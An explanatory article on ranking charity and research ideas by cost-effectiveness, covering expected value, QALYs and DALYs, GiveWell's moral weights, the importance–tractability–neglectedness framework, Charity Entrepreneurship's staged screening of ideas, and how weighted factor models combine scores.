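# Ranking research and intervention ideas by cost-effectiveness: methods, evidence and use in AI safety

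## What ranking by cost-effectiveness means

Ranking by cost-effectiveness is a way to choose among competing uses of money or work. Someone estimates how much good each option would do, divides that by its cost, ranks the options by the result, and funds them from the top down until the budget runs out. Health services use the method to decide which treatments to buy. Charitable foundations, organisations that start new charities, and people who plan research also use versions of it, often when they have hundreds of ideas and can fund only a few.

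In *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*, GiveWell, an American organisation that researches and recommends charities, gives rough estimates of what a donor could achieve with $10,000. The money could double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot (a condition present from birth that causes pain and limits movement) in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. The cost-effectiveness of each option is the good the donor can expect from it, divided by its cost. For the malaria programme, that is one death averted per $5,000.

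"Expect" here refers to expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the donor considers a fourth idea, a contribution to a drug trial with (to invent some numbers) a 1% chance of preventing 500 deaths and a 99% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is 0.01 × 500, or five deaths averted, which puts the trial above the malaria programme, although it will almost certainly fail. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, uses the same logic in its guide *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, where a 10% chance of solving a whole problem gets the same score as the certainty of solving a tenth of it. The organisation acknowledges that people who dislike risk may not value the two equally.

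The donor's money also adds to what others give, so the useful figure is marginal cost-effectiveness, which is the cost-effectiveness of the next dollar rather than the average for all dollars so far. GiveWell illustrates this with the charity Malaria Consortium. If other donors were going to give the charity $7.5 million, GiveWell would expect the next dollar to go to Chad rather than Burkina Faso, so the donor would need the estimate for Chad.

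Last, the donor needs to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the gift. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing on how to prioritise research, makes the comparison between a world with the extra investment and a world without it central to the whole exercise. If a health ministry would have treated half of the same children anyway, and the estimate ignored this, the $10,000 prevents one death and not two. (The difference a gift makes may also run on for decades through flow-through effects, its indirect and later consequences.)

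### Units of benefit

Dividing good by cost requires a unit of good. Health economists commonly use two. One is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which combines how long people live with how well they live. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science office, one year in full health counts as one QALY, as do two years at 50% of full health. NICE, the body that judges which treatments the English health service should fund, now uses a standard threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained.

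The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures health lost, so a good programme averts DALYs but adds QALYs. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2013) gives the example of a condition that makes someone deaf for the last ten years of life and then kills them five years early. It causes a loss of 5 + (10 × 33.3%) = 8.33 DALYs, where 33.3% is the severity weight for deafness. Reasonable people choose different severity weights and discounts for future years, and Ord thinks these choices can change the total by up to a factor of two. He accepts this because the options being compared often differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

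Neither unit gives the donor a way to compare saving a life with doubling someone's income for a year. GiveWell does this with moral weights. It assigned a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year and about 100 to averting a death, based partly on a 2019 survey of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. Averting a year lived with disability has a value of 2.3, multiplied by the severity of the disability. So a programme that spares 100 people a severe motor impairment (severity 0.4) for 30 years is worth 0.4 × 100 × 30 × 2.3 = 2,760 units, compared with about 10,000 for a programme that saves 100 lives.

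With these weights, the donor's malaria option scores about 200 and the cash option 15. A donor who valued an averted death at ten doublings of consumption instead of a hundred would find the two nearly equal, at 20 and 15. No amount of data can show which donor is right. GiveWell says it is unsatisfied with its weights and publishes a tool that lets readers enter their own.

GiveWell then compares programmes by expressing each result as a multiple of a benchmark. For years the benchmark was GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to poor households without conditions, so a programme at "10x cash" did ten times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly. GiveWell (2024) then re-estimated GiveDirectly's programme at three to four times the earlier figure. The largest change came from the extra consumption of people who had not received a transfer. To keep past estimates comparable, GiveWell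 stopped tying the benchmark to GiveDirectly in November 2025 and defined it by the cost of doubling consumption for a person living on $2.15 a day, which kept its value about the same. A programme now needs to reach six times the benchmark, a threshold that GiveWell (2026) lowered from eight when it expected to have more money to give. GiveWell calls its figures "extremely rough" and does not recommend grants based on them alone.

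Research is hard to measure in these units because nobody knows in advance how long a discovery will take or whether it will come at all. A net programme, by contrast, has a price per net and a measured effect on deaths. 80,000 Hours lists original research among the cases where ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis is extremely hard, along with political advocacy and any field without well-studied interventions. It adds that a physics breakthrough may matter a great deal even if no one can say how many people it will affect.

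There are two usual ways around this. One is to use a measure that should track long-run benefit, such as economic output or the risk that civilisation ends. The other is to translate indirect benefits into effects on health or income. For example, Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, estimates how faster innovation or more housing would affect health or income, then compares the result with more direct programmes. These estimates depend on whether the research succeeds, whether someone acts on it and whether the action improves lives, and the funder is often guessing at each of these.

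### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Where nobody has costed an intervention, it may still be possible to estimate the parts of its cost-effectiveness separately. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell developed a framework of this kind around 2013, according to the history in EA Forum's *ITN framework*, and Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. 80,000 Hours adopted that form, with "scale" and "solvability" as its names for importance and tractability. It has three ratios:

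- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiply them and the middle terms cancel. What remains is good done ÷ extra dollar, which is marginal cost-effectiveness.

Suppose the world spends $10 million a year on a disease, eliminating the disease would yield 1 million QALYs, and doubling the spending would solve 5% of the problem. Importance is then 10,000 QALYs per percentage point solved. Tractability is 0.05 percentage points for each 1% increase in resources, and a 1% increase costs $100,000. Multiplying importance by tractability and dividing by that cost gives 10,000 × 0.05 ÷ 100,000 = 0.005 QALYs per dollar, or $200 per QALY. If the world already spent $1 billion a year, and doubling that would still solve 5%, a QALY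 would cost $20,000.

This calculation assumes that each dollar added in a doubling of funding does the same amount of good. 80,000 Hours thinks returns probably diminish logarithmically. If so, the first extra dollar does about 1.4 times (1 ÷ ln 2) as much good as the average dollar in the doubling, which is a small error compared with the others in the estimate.

Because the inputs differ by such large factors, 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, and adds the scores instead of multiplying the inputs. The $10 million disease gets 8 for neglectedness and the $1 billion one gets 4. If one problem's total is at least four points higher than another's, 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that it is the better one to work on. It regards a gap of three points or less as a close call. Some totals imply that one problem is 10,000 times more pressing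 than another, but 80,000 Hours does not believe them, because a score that high may contain a mistake.

The framework has weaknesses that affect rankings. A narrowly defined problem tends to rank above a broad one, so "malaria" will look better than "global health", and an advocate can exploit this. Few people work on stopping the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think it very hard, so neglect alone is an ambiguous sign. Neglectedness also counts in an idea's favour only if returns diminish. A campaign that achieves nothing until it has majority support has increasing returns instead, and an extra dollar may do the most when the campaign already has many backers. For such cases, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replaced neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how existing work raises or lowers the value of more work.

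### How much the options differ

Ranking takes time and money, and it is worthwhile only if the options differ by more than the errors in the estimates. The best-known evidence that they do is Ord's analysis of the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a 2006 compendium from the World Bank. DCP2 estimated the cost-effectiveness of 108 health interventions, which ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. Moving money to the best intervention would multiply the benefit by about 15,000 if the money came from the worst, and by about 60 if it came from the median. If a funder had spread its money equally over all 108, the top fifth would have produced 80% of the benefit.

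Cost-effectiveness varies widely even among interventions for a single disease, such as HIV/AIDS. Antiretroviral drugs were an estimated 50 times as cost-effective as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS. Preventing transmission from mother to child was five times as cost-effective as the drugs, condom distribution about twice as cost-effective as preventing that transmission, and education for high-risk groups about twice as cost-effective as condom distribution. Ord allowed that the real differences might be smaller than the estimated ones. But if the best interventions in DCP2 were only a tenth as cost-effective as estimated, and the worst were ten times as cost-effective as estimated, the best would still be 150 times as cost-effective as the worst.

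The factor of 15,000 is a poor guide to what a funder can gain, though. In 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), Benjamin Todd points out that the worst intervention's effectiveness can be arbitrarily close to zero, which makes the ratio of best to worst arbitrarily large. A funder who picked at random would on average get the mean, which in DCP2 is 23 DALYs per $1,000, well above the median because a few excellent interventions raise it. Todd collected every dataset he could find in health, education, social policy and climate, and compared the top 2.5% of each with its mean and median.

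| Dataset | Median | Mean | Mean of top 2.5% | Top 2.5% ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries, DCP2 (DALYs averted per $1,000) | 5 | 23 | 250 | 11 |
| Public health in the UK (QALYs per £1,000) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 15 |
| US social policy, beneficial programmes only (benefit ÷ cost) | 5 | 22 | 360 | 16 |
| Schooling in low- and middle-income countries (adjusted school years per $100) | 0.64 | 7.1 | 140 | 20 |
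| Cutting greenhouse gases (tonnes per $1,000) | 10 | 23 | 180 | 8 |

The pattern Ord found in health also appears in other fields. In the larger datasets, the top 2.5% of interventions were 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean. About 19% of the US social policies made people worse off.

These results were known only after the fact, but a funder has to choose beforehand. Todd compares this to a lottery, where one ticket turns out to be worth a fortune even though all the tickets were worth the same before the draw. The highest estimate is also, on average, too high, because errors in an option's favor help it rank first (the optimizer's curse). Other funders may also have already funded the best opportunities, as the Gates Foundation and aid agencies have largely done with childhood vaccination.

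DCP2 estimated that bednets avert 90 DALYs per $1,000. GiveWell's 2022 figures, at just under $5,000 per life saved and 30 DALYs per life, imply about 6, a fifteenth of that estimate. Todd attributes some of the fall to used-up opportunities and most of it to errors in the first estimate. The ratio between bednets and the median intervention may still be the same, because nobody has scrutinised the median intervention as closely and its figure could be inflated by the same factor.

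Other considerations suggest the data understate the spread. The malaria death rate in Burkina Faso is about 50 times that in India, so the same net does far more good in Burkina Faso. More seriously for anyone ranking research, the datasets leave out most research and advocacy, which Todd thinks produced many of the best results in the history of philanthropy.

Todd guesses overall that the best 2.5% of measurable interventions in a field are really 3 to 10 times better than the mean, with the lower end more likely, and that including unmeasurable interventions might widen the spread by another 2 to 10 times. When Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed experts in global poverty in 2020, the median answer was that the best charity is 100 times as cost-effective as the average one. Todd suspects that many of the experts were comparing the best charity with the median one, or judging in hindsight,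 but he grants that they know the field better than he does.

His own range is a judgement that no one has derived from a model, but it is enough to justify the effort. At a factor of three, a funder who spent half the budget finding the best option and the other half funding it would do 1.5 times as much good as one who spent the whole budget on an option picked at random.

People disagree about how to find that option. Some score each idea against several criteria, such as cost, strength of evidence and neglectedness, and combine the scores. Others build an explicit model that links cost to outcome through stated assumptions, so that anyone can see which number affects the result most. Others ask a panel of experts to rate the ideas and pool the answers, expecting individual errors to partly cancel. And some make the estimates but are willing to overrule them using informed judgement, because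 they think the numbers leave out too much of what an experienced person knows.

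## Building a long list of ideas and cutting it in stages

A funder can rank only the ideas that someone has written down, so every ranking method starts with a long list of candidates. Somebody then has to shorten the list without researching every entry properly. Charity Entrepreneurship, now a programme of Ambitious Impact (AIM), researches ideas for new charities and recruits people to found them. It has published how it builds and shortens its list, with the hours it plans for each stage. It says it has helped launch over 50 charities since 2018, according to Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), an interview with AIM's chief executive, Samantha Kagel.

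### Where the ideas come from

The easiest source of ideas is other people's lists. The 256 ideas in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Health and Development Policy* (2020) came mainly from GiveWell, the World Health Organization, a few other research bodies and funders, and *Disease Control Priorities*, the series whose second edition Ord analysed. The drawback is that other funders have read the same lists and may already have acted on the ideas in them.

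A researcher can also start from problems and look for solutions to each. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Idea Sort Report* describes how its researchers did this for animals. They went through a scoring system for animal welfare column by column, asking whether anything could target the weakness in each. They also considered whether interventions for humans might work on animals, and checked a list of all animal groups for any they had missed.

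Taken further, this becomes a grid with problems as rows and types of action (fund research, change a law, run an information campaign) as columns. Thirty problems and ten types of action make 300 combinations. Most will be useless, but an empty cell shows a gap that a brainstorm could easily miss. Part of the 2020 health policy list follows this pattern, pairing "fund more research" with green energy, antimicrobial drugs, pain medication, cluster headaches and crops.

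Experts can fill gaps in two ways. Charity Entrepreneurship shows them its list and asks what is missing. In the CHNRI method, which health researchers use to set research priorities, experts propose the ideas themselves. The organisers ask dozens of leading experts for several of their best ideas each, then merge similar ones and remove duplicates, which leaves 100 to 200 (Rudan, 2025, *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*). Rudan adds that AI models can now propose ideas too. Reviewing a finished list takes an expert less time than proposing ideas, but someone who has just read 250 ideas will probably suggest more of the same kind.

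AIM has widened its sources of ideas since 2020. Kagel says charities AIM has already launched often report a related problem they have no capacity to take on. A charity's approach may also work in a second country. After Ansh trained hospital staff in India in "kangaroo care" (skin-to-skin contact for premature babies), AIM launched another organisation to provide it in Nigeria. In *Growth Research, a Methods Site, and SADs 2.0 (AIM Research Update)*, Fairless, Murar and Cox (2026) invited anyone to submit ideas on livelihoods and economic growth through a form. AIM also considers proposals from trusted collaborators and applicants to its programme, and aims to judge them all by the same criteria.

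At this point it helps to keep the standard low. In *Deciding what project org to start*, the founder of Catalyze, a non-profit that supports the growth of AI safety as a field, describes using a small version of this procedure to choose what to found. The founder advises thinking of ideas separately from selecting them, and adding anything that intuitively sounds worthwhile. This produced about 85 ideas.

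How researchers merge or split similar ideas affects the later ranking. Charity Entrepreneurship combined antimicrobial research and cluster headache research into one proposal, a campaign for rich countries to spend more on research that does the most good. If it had kept every variant, one underlying idea could have taken several places on the shortlist. But merging can hide a good idea inside a mediocre one, and splitting gives narrow ideas the same advantage that "malaria" has over "global health".

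### From 1,000 ideas to eight

In 2020 Charity Entrepreneurship had over 1,000 ideas in four cause areas: animal welfare, mental health, family planning, and health and development policy. An 80-hour report on each would have taken 80,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for 40 people. Charity Entrepreneurship instead spent 20 minutes on each idea to cut the list to about 100.

The researchers spent five of those 20 minutes on each of four methods: a rough cost-effectiveness estimate, expert opinion, a weighted factor model (a table that scores each idea on fixed criteria), and "informed consideration", which follows no set procedure and can include soft evidence. Five minutes is too short to interview an expert about one idea, so they asked each expert about many ideas at once. Even so, the expert stage in health policy took the longest and finished last, although it was meant to come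 first.

The four scores were on very different scales. One idea's cost-effectiveness score was 0.3, another's about 125,000 and another's 723 million. Scores are usually put on a common scale by converting them to standard deviations from the mean, but the highest score was so large that this left the first two ideas only 0.0004 apart. Charity Entrepreneurship therefore converted each score to a percentile, which put the three ideas at the 16th, 95th and 99th, and averaged each idea's percentiles from the four methods. This discards information about how much better one idea is than another, which seems right for a five-minute estimate that Charity Entrepreneurship thought could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

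The researchers then spent two more hours on each surviving idea. They used only one method, because they expected half an hour on each of the four to tell them little that five minutes had not. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Prioritizing Ideas* explains how they matched methods to cause areas. They relied on experts for family planning, where experts tended to agree. For mental health, they built cost-effectiveness models because they expected large differences and found few models that compared interventions. They used a weighted factor model for animal welfare, where there was little hard data and experts disagreed, and informed consideration for health policy, because it was the most complex and varied of the four areas. The drawback of using one method was that the researchers could not use another to check for the errors it tended to make, at least until the 80-hour reports.

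In health policy, the first sort cut the list from 256 ideas to 31, and the two-hour reports cut it to 7. Regulation of lead paint ranked first in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Top Health and Development Policy Charity Ideas We're Researching in 2020* (2020). Lead paint does great damage to health and income, and only 36% of countries regulated it. The 80-hour reports, which used all four methods again, cut the health policy list to two ideas. Charity Entrepreneurship (2020) recommended eight ideas across the four areas.

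In Charity Entrepreneurship's earlier years, about half of its top charities came from ideas that looked very strong within the first hour of research, and the other half were somewhat surprising. This is only mildly reassuring about whether 20 minutes was enough, because it covers only the ideas that survived, and nobody researched the rejected ones for long enough to learn how many were good.

Later versions of the process moved more work into the middle stages. The table compares the plans for a single cause area in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2019/2020* and *Our Research Process 2023-2024*. It leaves out time spent designing the process and writing up the results.

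| Stage | Ideas left, 2019/20 | Hours, 2019/20 | Ideas left, 2023–24 | Hours, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | 300 | 25 | 150–400 | 50 |
| Quick sort | 30 | 100 | 50 | 120 |
| Closer sort | 10 | 60 | 15 | 130 |
| Expert interviews and cases against | none planned | none planned | 10 | 150 |
| Full reports | 1–4 | 800 | 2–4 | 700–900 |

The time spent choosing which ideas deserved a full report rose from 160 to 400 hours, while the time spent on the reports themselves hardly changed. In the quick sort, two researchers now rate each idea independently, for 2 to 12 minutes each, and then meet to decide. In the closer sort, researchers spend 40 minutes on the strength of an idea's evidence, 15 on the ways a new charity might fail and 30 on a quantitative model.

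Charity Entrepreneurship also lists the tests that an idea must pass, in order of priority. An idea in global health policy must first be five times as cost-effective as the top charities that GiveWell has evaluated. The next tests are good evidence, few ways for a new charity to fail, variety among the recommendations and, last, highest expected value. Evidence ranked fourth in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2021-2022* and second two years later.

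The 2025 and 2026 rounds have followed the same general process as earlier ones. In the first half of 2025, Charity Entrepreneurship examined global health ideas and climate interventions that also benefit human health or animals. It recommended six, including training brick kiln owners to cut their emissions. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research* now describes starting with hundreds of ideas per cause area, researching them in increasingly deep rounds, and ending with three to five. AIM put its guidance on prioritisation and cost-effectiveness on a public site in June 2026.

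### Looking for reasons to reject

The same summary gives the rule for advancing ideas between rounds: "Ideas that we can't discredit move forward for further interrogation." A charity needs an intervention that works, a government or population that will accept it, an affordable cost and a gap that nobody else is filling. If any of these is missing, the others hardly matter. Researchers can often find a missing condition in an hour or two, whereas confirming all four takes a long time.

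Many of the 31 health policy ideas were cut this way. Voter information campaigns had looked promising, but the researcher found a meta-analysis of seven randomised trials that showed no effect on how people voted. Development Media International was already running, or was better placed to run, mass-media campaigns on breastfeeding and handwashing. Salt iodisation was cheap and sustainable, but many other organisations were already working on it. Health systems were already switching to a faster tuberculosis test on the World Health Organization's recommendation.

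Later versions of the process include a check for objections that apply to many ideas at once, before anyone rates individual ideas. In 2020, one such objection applied to several proposals to persuade governments to fund more research. If the money came out of aid budgets, it might displace aid projects that worked.

Before the full reports, researchers in the 2023–24 process identify one to six crucial considerations or arguments against each idea. They spend 90 minutes on each one, or 1.5 to 9 hours per idea. A full report takes 70 to 180 hours (700 hours over ten ideas, or 900 over five). If a check takes *c* hours and has probability *p* of finding a fatal flaw that saves a *D*-hour report, it saves time on average whenever *p* is greater than *c* ÷ *D*. That threshold is 13% for a nine-hour check before a 70-hour report and under 1% for a 90-minute check before a 180-hour report. By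 the same logic, researchers should start with the checks that have the highest chance of rejecting the idea per hour.

Rejecting an idea because of a quick objection is risky, since the objection may be wrong. When Ansh was starting, an obvious question was why existing organisations did not expand instead, and a researcher in a hurry could have rejected the idea at that point. AIM found that providing training and equipment was more cost-effective than setting up whole wards, and that Ansh was well placed to provide them. Ansh now treats over 1,600 babies a month. AIM sometimes reopens a rejected idea when a research partner sends new evidence.

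Reading alone won't reveal other flaws. The Maternal Health Initiative, another charity that AIM launched, drew on a large body of research on care after childbirth. The charity then collected its own data, found that the earlier research had tracked the wrong outcomes, and closed. About a quarter of AIM's charities close within two years, and Kagel thinks the figure could be higher, because she would rather a charity close than continue with middling results.

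### More ideas or better estimates

A researcher with a fixed number of hours can look briefly at many ideas or closely at a few. If the true values of ideas follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 ideas will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 will be 2.51 above it, and the best of 1,000 will be 3.24 above it, so each tenfold increase in the length of the list adds less than the one before.

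But the researcher sees only scores, not true values. If scores have a correlation of *r* with true values, the top-scoring idea is worth, on average, *r* times those figures.

| Ideas on the list | Best idea | Idea picked, *r* = 0.5 | Idea picked, *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.92 |

A careful look at 100 ideas (2.26) beats a rough look at 1,000 (1.62). To do as well with the longer list, the researcher would need a correlation of about 0.7. A list of ten ideas does worse than either (1.54), even if the researcher knows each idea's true value exactly.

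Working in stages gets most of the benefit of both a long list and careful study. Suppose the researcher scores 1,000 ideas at *r* = 0.5, keeps the top 100, scores those again at *r* = 0.9 and picks the winner. If the errors in the two rounds are independent, the pick is worth about 2.8, nearly as much as if the researcher had studied all 1,000 carefully. The first cut will still remove the best idea about one time in three. Under a normal distribution, this loses little value because several of the remaining ideas are almost as good.

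The correlations here are invented, and two of the model's assumptions lead the table to overstate the value of a longer list. The model treats the ideas as independent, but a list of 1,000 with many near-duplicates is in effect much shorter. It also draws every idea from the same distribution, but the last few hundred may well be worse than the first hundred because people tend to write down the obvious good ones early.

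The most doubtful assumption is that values are normally distributed, and it biases the result in the other direction. In Ord's health data, a few interventions were far better than the rest, and *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* cites an argument by Paul Christiano that the same is true of whole causes. If each standard deviation instead multiplies an idea's value by ten, the careful look at 100 ideas typically finds one worth about 180 times the median idea, and the rough look at 1,000 finds one worth about 42 times the median. On average, however, the careful look is only about one and a half times as good, because a roughly scored idea has a larger chance of being far better than its score. Losing the best idea at the first cut also does much more harm, since the runner-up may be worth only a fraction as much. A researcher who expects values like these has reason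 to let more ideas through the early rounds, especially uncertain ones that could be very good.

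## Scoring ideas against weighted criteria

After an initial screening, a researcher still has to compare ideas that differ in many ways. One may have excellent evidence but no obvious funder, while another is cheap but hard to run. In a weighted factor model, the researcher scores every idea on every criterion, combines the scores using fixed weights, and ranks the ideas by the result.

Research funders also score options against fixed criteria. MTPConnect ran an AUD 47 million research programme on cardiovascular disease and diabetes for the Australian Government. *Prioritisation* describes how it assessed unmet medical needs against six criteria, including clinical impact and quality of life. Animal Charity Evaluators' *How We Evaluate Charities* describes a weighted factor model that gives a rough estimate of a charity's expected impact.

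### The case for fixed criteria

Researchers who study ideas one at a time can easily ask different questions about each. If they check whether anyone would fund a new vaccine charity but never check this for a tobacco tax campaign, the campaign may rank higher only because nobody looked for its weakness. With a weighted factor model, they ask the same questions about both ideas and spend the same time on each, so a gap in the research is less likely to favour one of them. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Model* lists this first among the method's advantages.

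The table can also include factors that are hard to measure. A researcher can't look up how hard it would be to found a charity in India, as they can the number of people measles affects, but they can score that difficulty out of ten, in the same way for every idea. A cost-effectiveness estimate, by contrast, often accounts for the strength of the evidence only as a discount at the end, and may leave out a shortage of staff or funders altogether.

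Anyone who disagrees with a ranking can find the column responsible, change a score or a weight, and see the effect. Researchers choose the questions and weights beforehand, so they have less room to steer the result toward a favourite. Charity Entrepreneurship expects this method to lead researchers with different intuitions to the same conclusion more often. Researchers can also check later which columns best predicted their final decisions, which is difficult with an interview.

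Finally, a weighted factor model limits how much any single estimate can affect the result, because each criterion can add only so much to the total. Charity Entrepreneurship calls this "sandboxing". In a cost-effectiveness estimate, one enormous number can outweigh all the others, as when an intervention would affect a huge number of animals but has very little chance of working. The limit is useful when the enormous number is a guess, like the cost-effectiveness score of 723 million in the 2020 quick sort.

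### Combining the model with other methods

Even so, Charity Entrepreneurship planned in 2019/20 to give the weighted factor model only a quarter to a half of the weight in its final verdict on an idea. The model is rigid, so a criterion that matters for most ideas can count heavily against one for which it hardly matters, and a consideration that applies to only one idea is left out. Charity Entrepreneurship also worried that few organisations use such models as formally as it does, perhaps for a good reason it did not know about. That worry seems overstated, since governments use a similar method, multi-criteria decision analysis, to compare policies.

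The rest of the verdict came mainly from three other methods, all of which have weaknesses. Cost-effectiveness estimates quantify the comparison, but Charity Entrepreneurship's *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* warns that they are prone to errors and can fail to adjust for prior views. Experts can give a broad overview of a field, but Charity Entrepreneurship's *Expert View* acknowledges that they have cognitive biases.

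The remaining method is informed consideration, in which the lead researcher investigates an idea without a preset list of questions, then writes down how promising it seems and why. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Informed Consideration* describes it as the organization's method closest to common sense. A researcher might have doubts about an idea after several conversations at a conference but be unable to say who raised them. Another might notice that an intervention makes sense only when paired with a second one, or that a number in the cost-effectiveness model feels far too high. Researchers also use this time for questions that could settle whether an idea is promising. For a therapy app, they might ask whether online therapy works at all. They also imagine that the charity has failed a year from now and write down why.

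Informed consideration has a weakness, which is that one person does all of it. A sceptic may spend the hours looking for flaws while an optimist spends them planning the launch, so two reports can differ because different people wrote them, even if the ideas are equally good. Charity Entrepreneurship therefore gave informed consideration only a tenth to a fifth of the weight, although the method took 20 of the 80 hours in a full report, the same as each of the others.

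Using several methods helps most when their errors are independent. Here they are only partly independent, because the same researcher fills in the table, builds the cost-effectiveness model and interprets the interviews. Agreement among all four methods is therefore weaker evidence for an idea than agreement among four separate teams would be.

### Choosing criteria and weights

Charity Entrepreneurship used four main criteria in 2019/20, each with several parts:

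- **Strength of the idea:** the evidence, the path from action to impact, and other people's cost-effectiveness estimates.
- **Limiting factors:** funding, talent, the size of the problem, logistics, and whether someone else would do the work anyway.
- **Execution difficulty:** how hard the charity is to found and run, how soon it can tell whether it is working, and its chance of success.
- **Externalities:** side effects within and outside the cause area (including flow-through effects), and what others could learn from the project.

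According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Modelling*, a good criterion is relevant to the goal, applies to all the options and is practical to score. It must also distinguish between the options, since a criterion on which every idea scores "medium" cannot affect the ranking. In its research training guide, AIM describes choosing countries for a charity that would reduce salt in food. The researchers used each country's salt consumption rather than its processed food consumption because the salt data were more detailed and closer to what the charity would change.

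The researcher then defines the points on each scale. For evidence, 0 might mean no studies, 5 one good randomised trial, and 10 several trials in different countries with similar results. Without such definitions, two researchers who agree about the evidence may score it differently. If the researcher plans to add the scores, equal steps should also be equally valuable, so that moving from 0 to 5 is worth as much as moving from 5 to 10.

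A criterion's weight should depend on both its importance and how much the options vary on it, but many analysts consider only importance (Parnell and Trainor, 2009). Even if a funder cares about saving lives more than anything else, that criterion should have little effect on the choice if every idea on the list would save between 100 and 105 lives.

Swing weighting deals with this by basing the weights on the actual range between the worst and best ideas on each criterion. The funder imagines an option that scores as low as the worst idea on every criterion, then picks the criterion they would most want to raise to the best idea's score. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the funder rates the other swings against it. If benefit gets 100, evidence 60 and ease of execution 40, the weights are 50%, 30% and 20%. The technique belongs to multi-criteria decision analysis, whose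 theory Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). In *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, the UK government calls swing weighting the critical element of the analysis.

*Add or multiply?* (Tofallis, 2014) gives an example of the trouble caused by ignoring the range of scores. The compilers of a British university guide said they gave equal weight to four measures of business schools, after converting each to z-scores (the number of standard deviations above or below the mean). When Tofallis followed their method, the London School of Economics came seventh instead of second. The compilers explained that they had reduced the weight of student satisfaction because the schools' scores on it were so close together that tiny differences had large effects.

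Charity Entrepreneurship recommends z-scores because a researcher may give scores from 1 to 10 for scale but only 4s and 5s for tractability, which gives scale more influence than intended. Z-scores correct for this, but they also exaggerate small differences when the ideas really are about equally tractable. Setting fixed endpoints for each scale and then using swing weights avoids both problems.

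Charity Entrepreneurship used a method close to swing weighting to choose its first charity. It weighted each criterion by its importance and by how much it expected the options to vary on it, and spent one month of a six-month project on the criteria. It gave the most weight to cost-effectiveness, flexibility and scalability. It used the scores to cut 30 interventions to eight, and further research led to a charity that sends text-message reminders about vaccinations. The team later wished it had spoken sooner to experts, who could have ruled out some options more quickly.

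Weights also depend on what the funder wants from a particular round. In its 2024 *Assessment and scoring guidance*, MBIE, a New Zealand ministry that funds research, gave scientific excellence a weight of 25% for research programmes and 50% for its Smart Ideas scheme.

### Adding or multiplying the scores

Most weighted factor models add the weighted scores, which can put the wrong idea first, as the invented example below shows. Each score in it is proportional to the quantity it stands for, except the cost score, which doubles when the cost halves.

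| | Idea A | Idea B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if it succeeds | 10,000 units | 500 units |
| Chance of success | 20% | 80% |
| Cost | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Expected units per $1 million | 2,000 | 800 |
| Scores for benefit, chance and cost | 10, 2, 5 | 0.5, 8, 10 |
| Sum of scores | 17 | 18.5 |
| Product of scores | 100 | 40 |

A does 2.5 times as much expected good per dollar as B, but B's scores add up to more. A's benefit is 20 times as large, which puts it ahead by 9.5 points, but B gains 11 points on A by being four times as likely to succeed and costing half as much. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them gives 100 for A and 40 for B, which matches the true ratio of 2.5.

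Changing the weights does not solve the problem. If benefit counted one and a half times as much as each of the other criteria, A would win 22 to 18.75. But A would still win, 20 to 18.75, if it had no chance of success.

A researcher should multiply an idea's benefit by its chance of success and divide by its cost, because an idea with no benefit or no chance of success is worthless however well it scores otherwise. Separate benefits should be added, because a charity that prevents deaths and also collects data still does some good if the data turn out to be useless. Tofallis suggests asking whether one would trade one criterion for another at the same rate across the whole range. If so, adding is appropriate. If the trade makes more sense in percentages, such as 1% more of one for 1% less of the other, multiplying is better.

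Adding scores can also favour lopsided options. If one applicant scores 9 for skill and 1 for personality, and another scores the reverse, each totals 10, while an all-rounder with 4 for each totals 8. No weights will make the all-rounder win when scores are added. Multiplying them instead gives the all-rounder 16 and the others 9 each. Tofallis cites a Polish law that required public bodies to be more open about the weights they used to judge bids. The organisers found they had to choose between the cheapest and worst offer and the best and most expensive one.

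In a multiplied score, a weight is the power to which a criterion's score is raised, so a weight of 0.5 means that a 1% improvement on that criterion raises the total by about 0.5%. In the example with A and B, each power has to be 1, because any other power would distort expected benefit per dollar. Adding the logarithms of the scores gives the same ranking as multiplying them, which is why 80,000 Hours can add its points for importance, tractability and neglectedness.

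Multiplying scores requires a scale with a true zero, where 8 means twice as much as 4. Costs and probabilities meet this condition, but a researcher's score for "ease of finding founders" may not. A zero on any criterion also makes the product zero, which rules the idea out. That is reasonable if the idea has no chance of success, but dangerous if the zero is only a rough rating.

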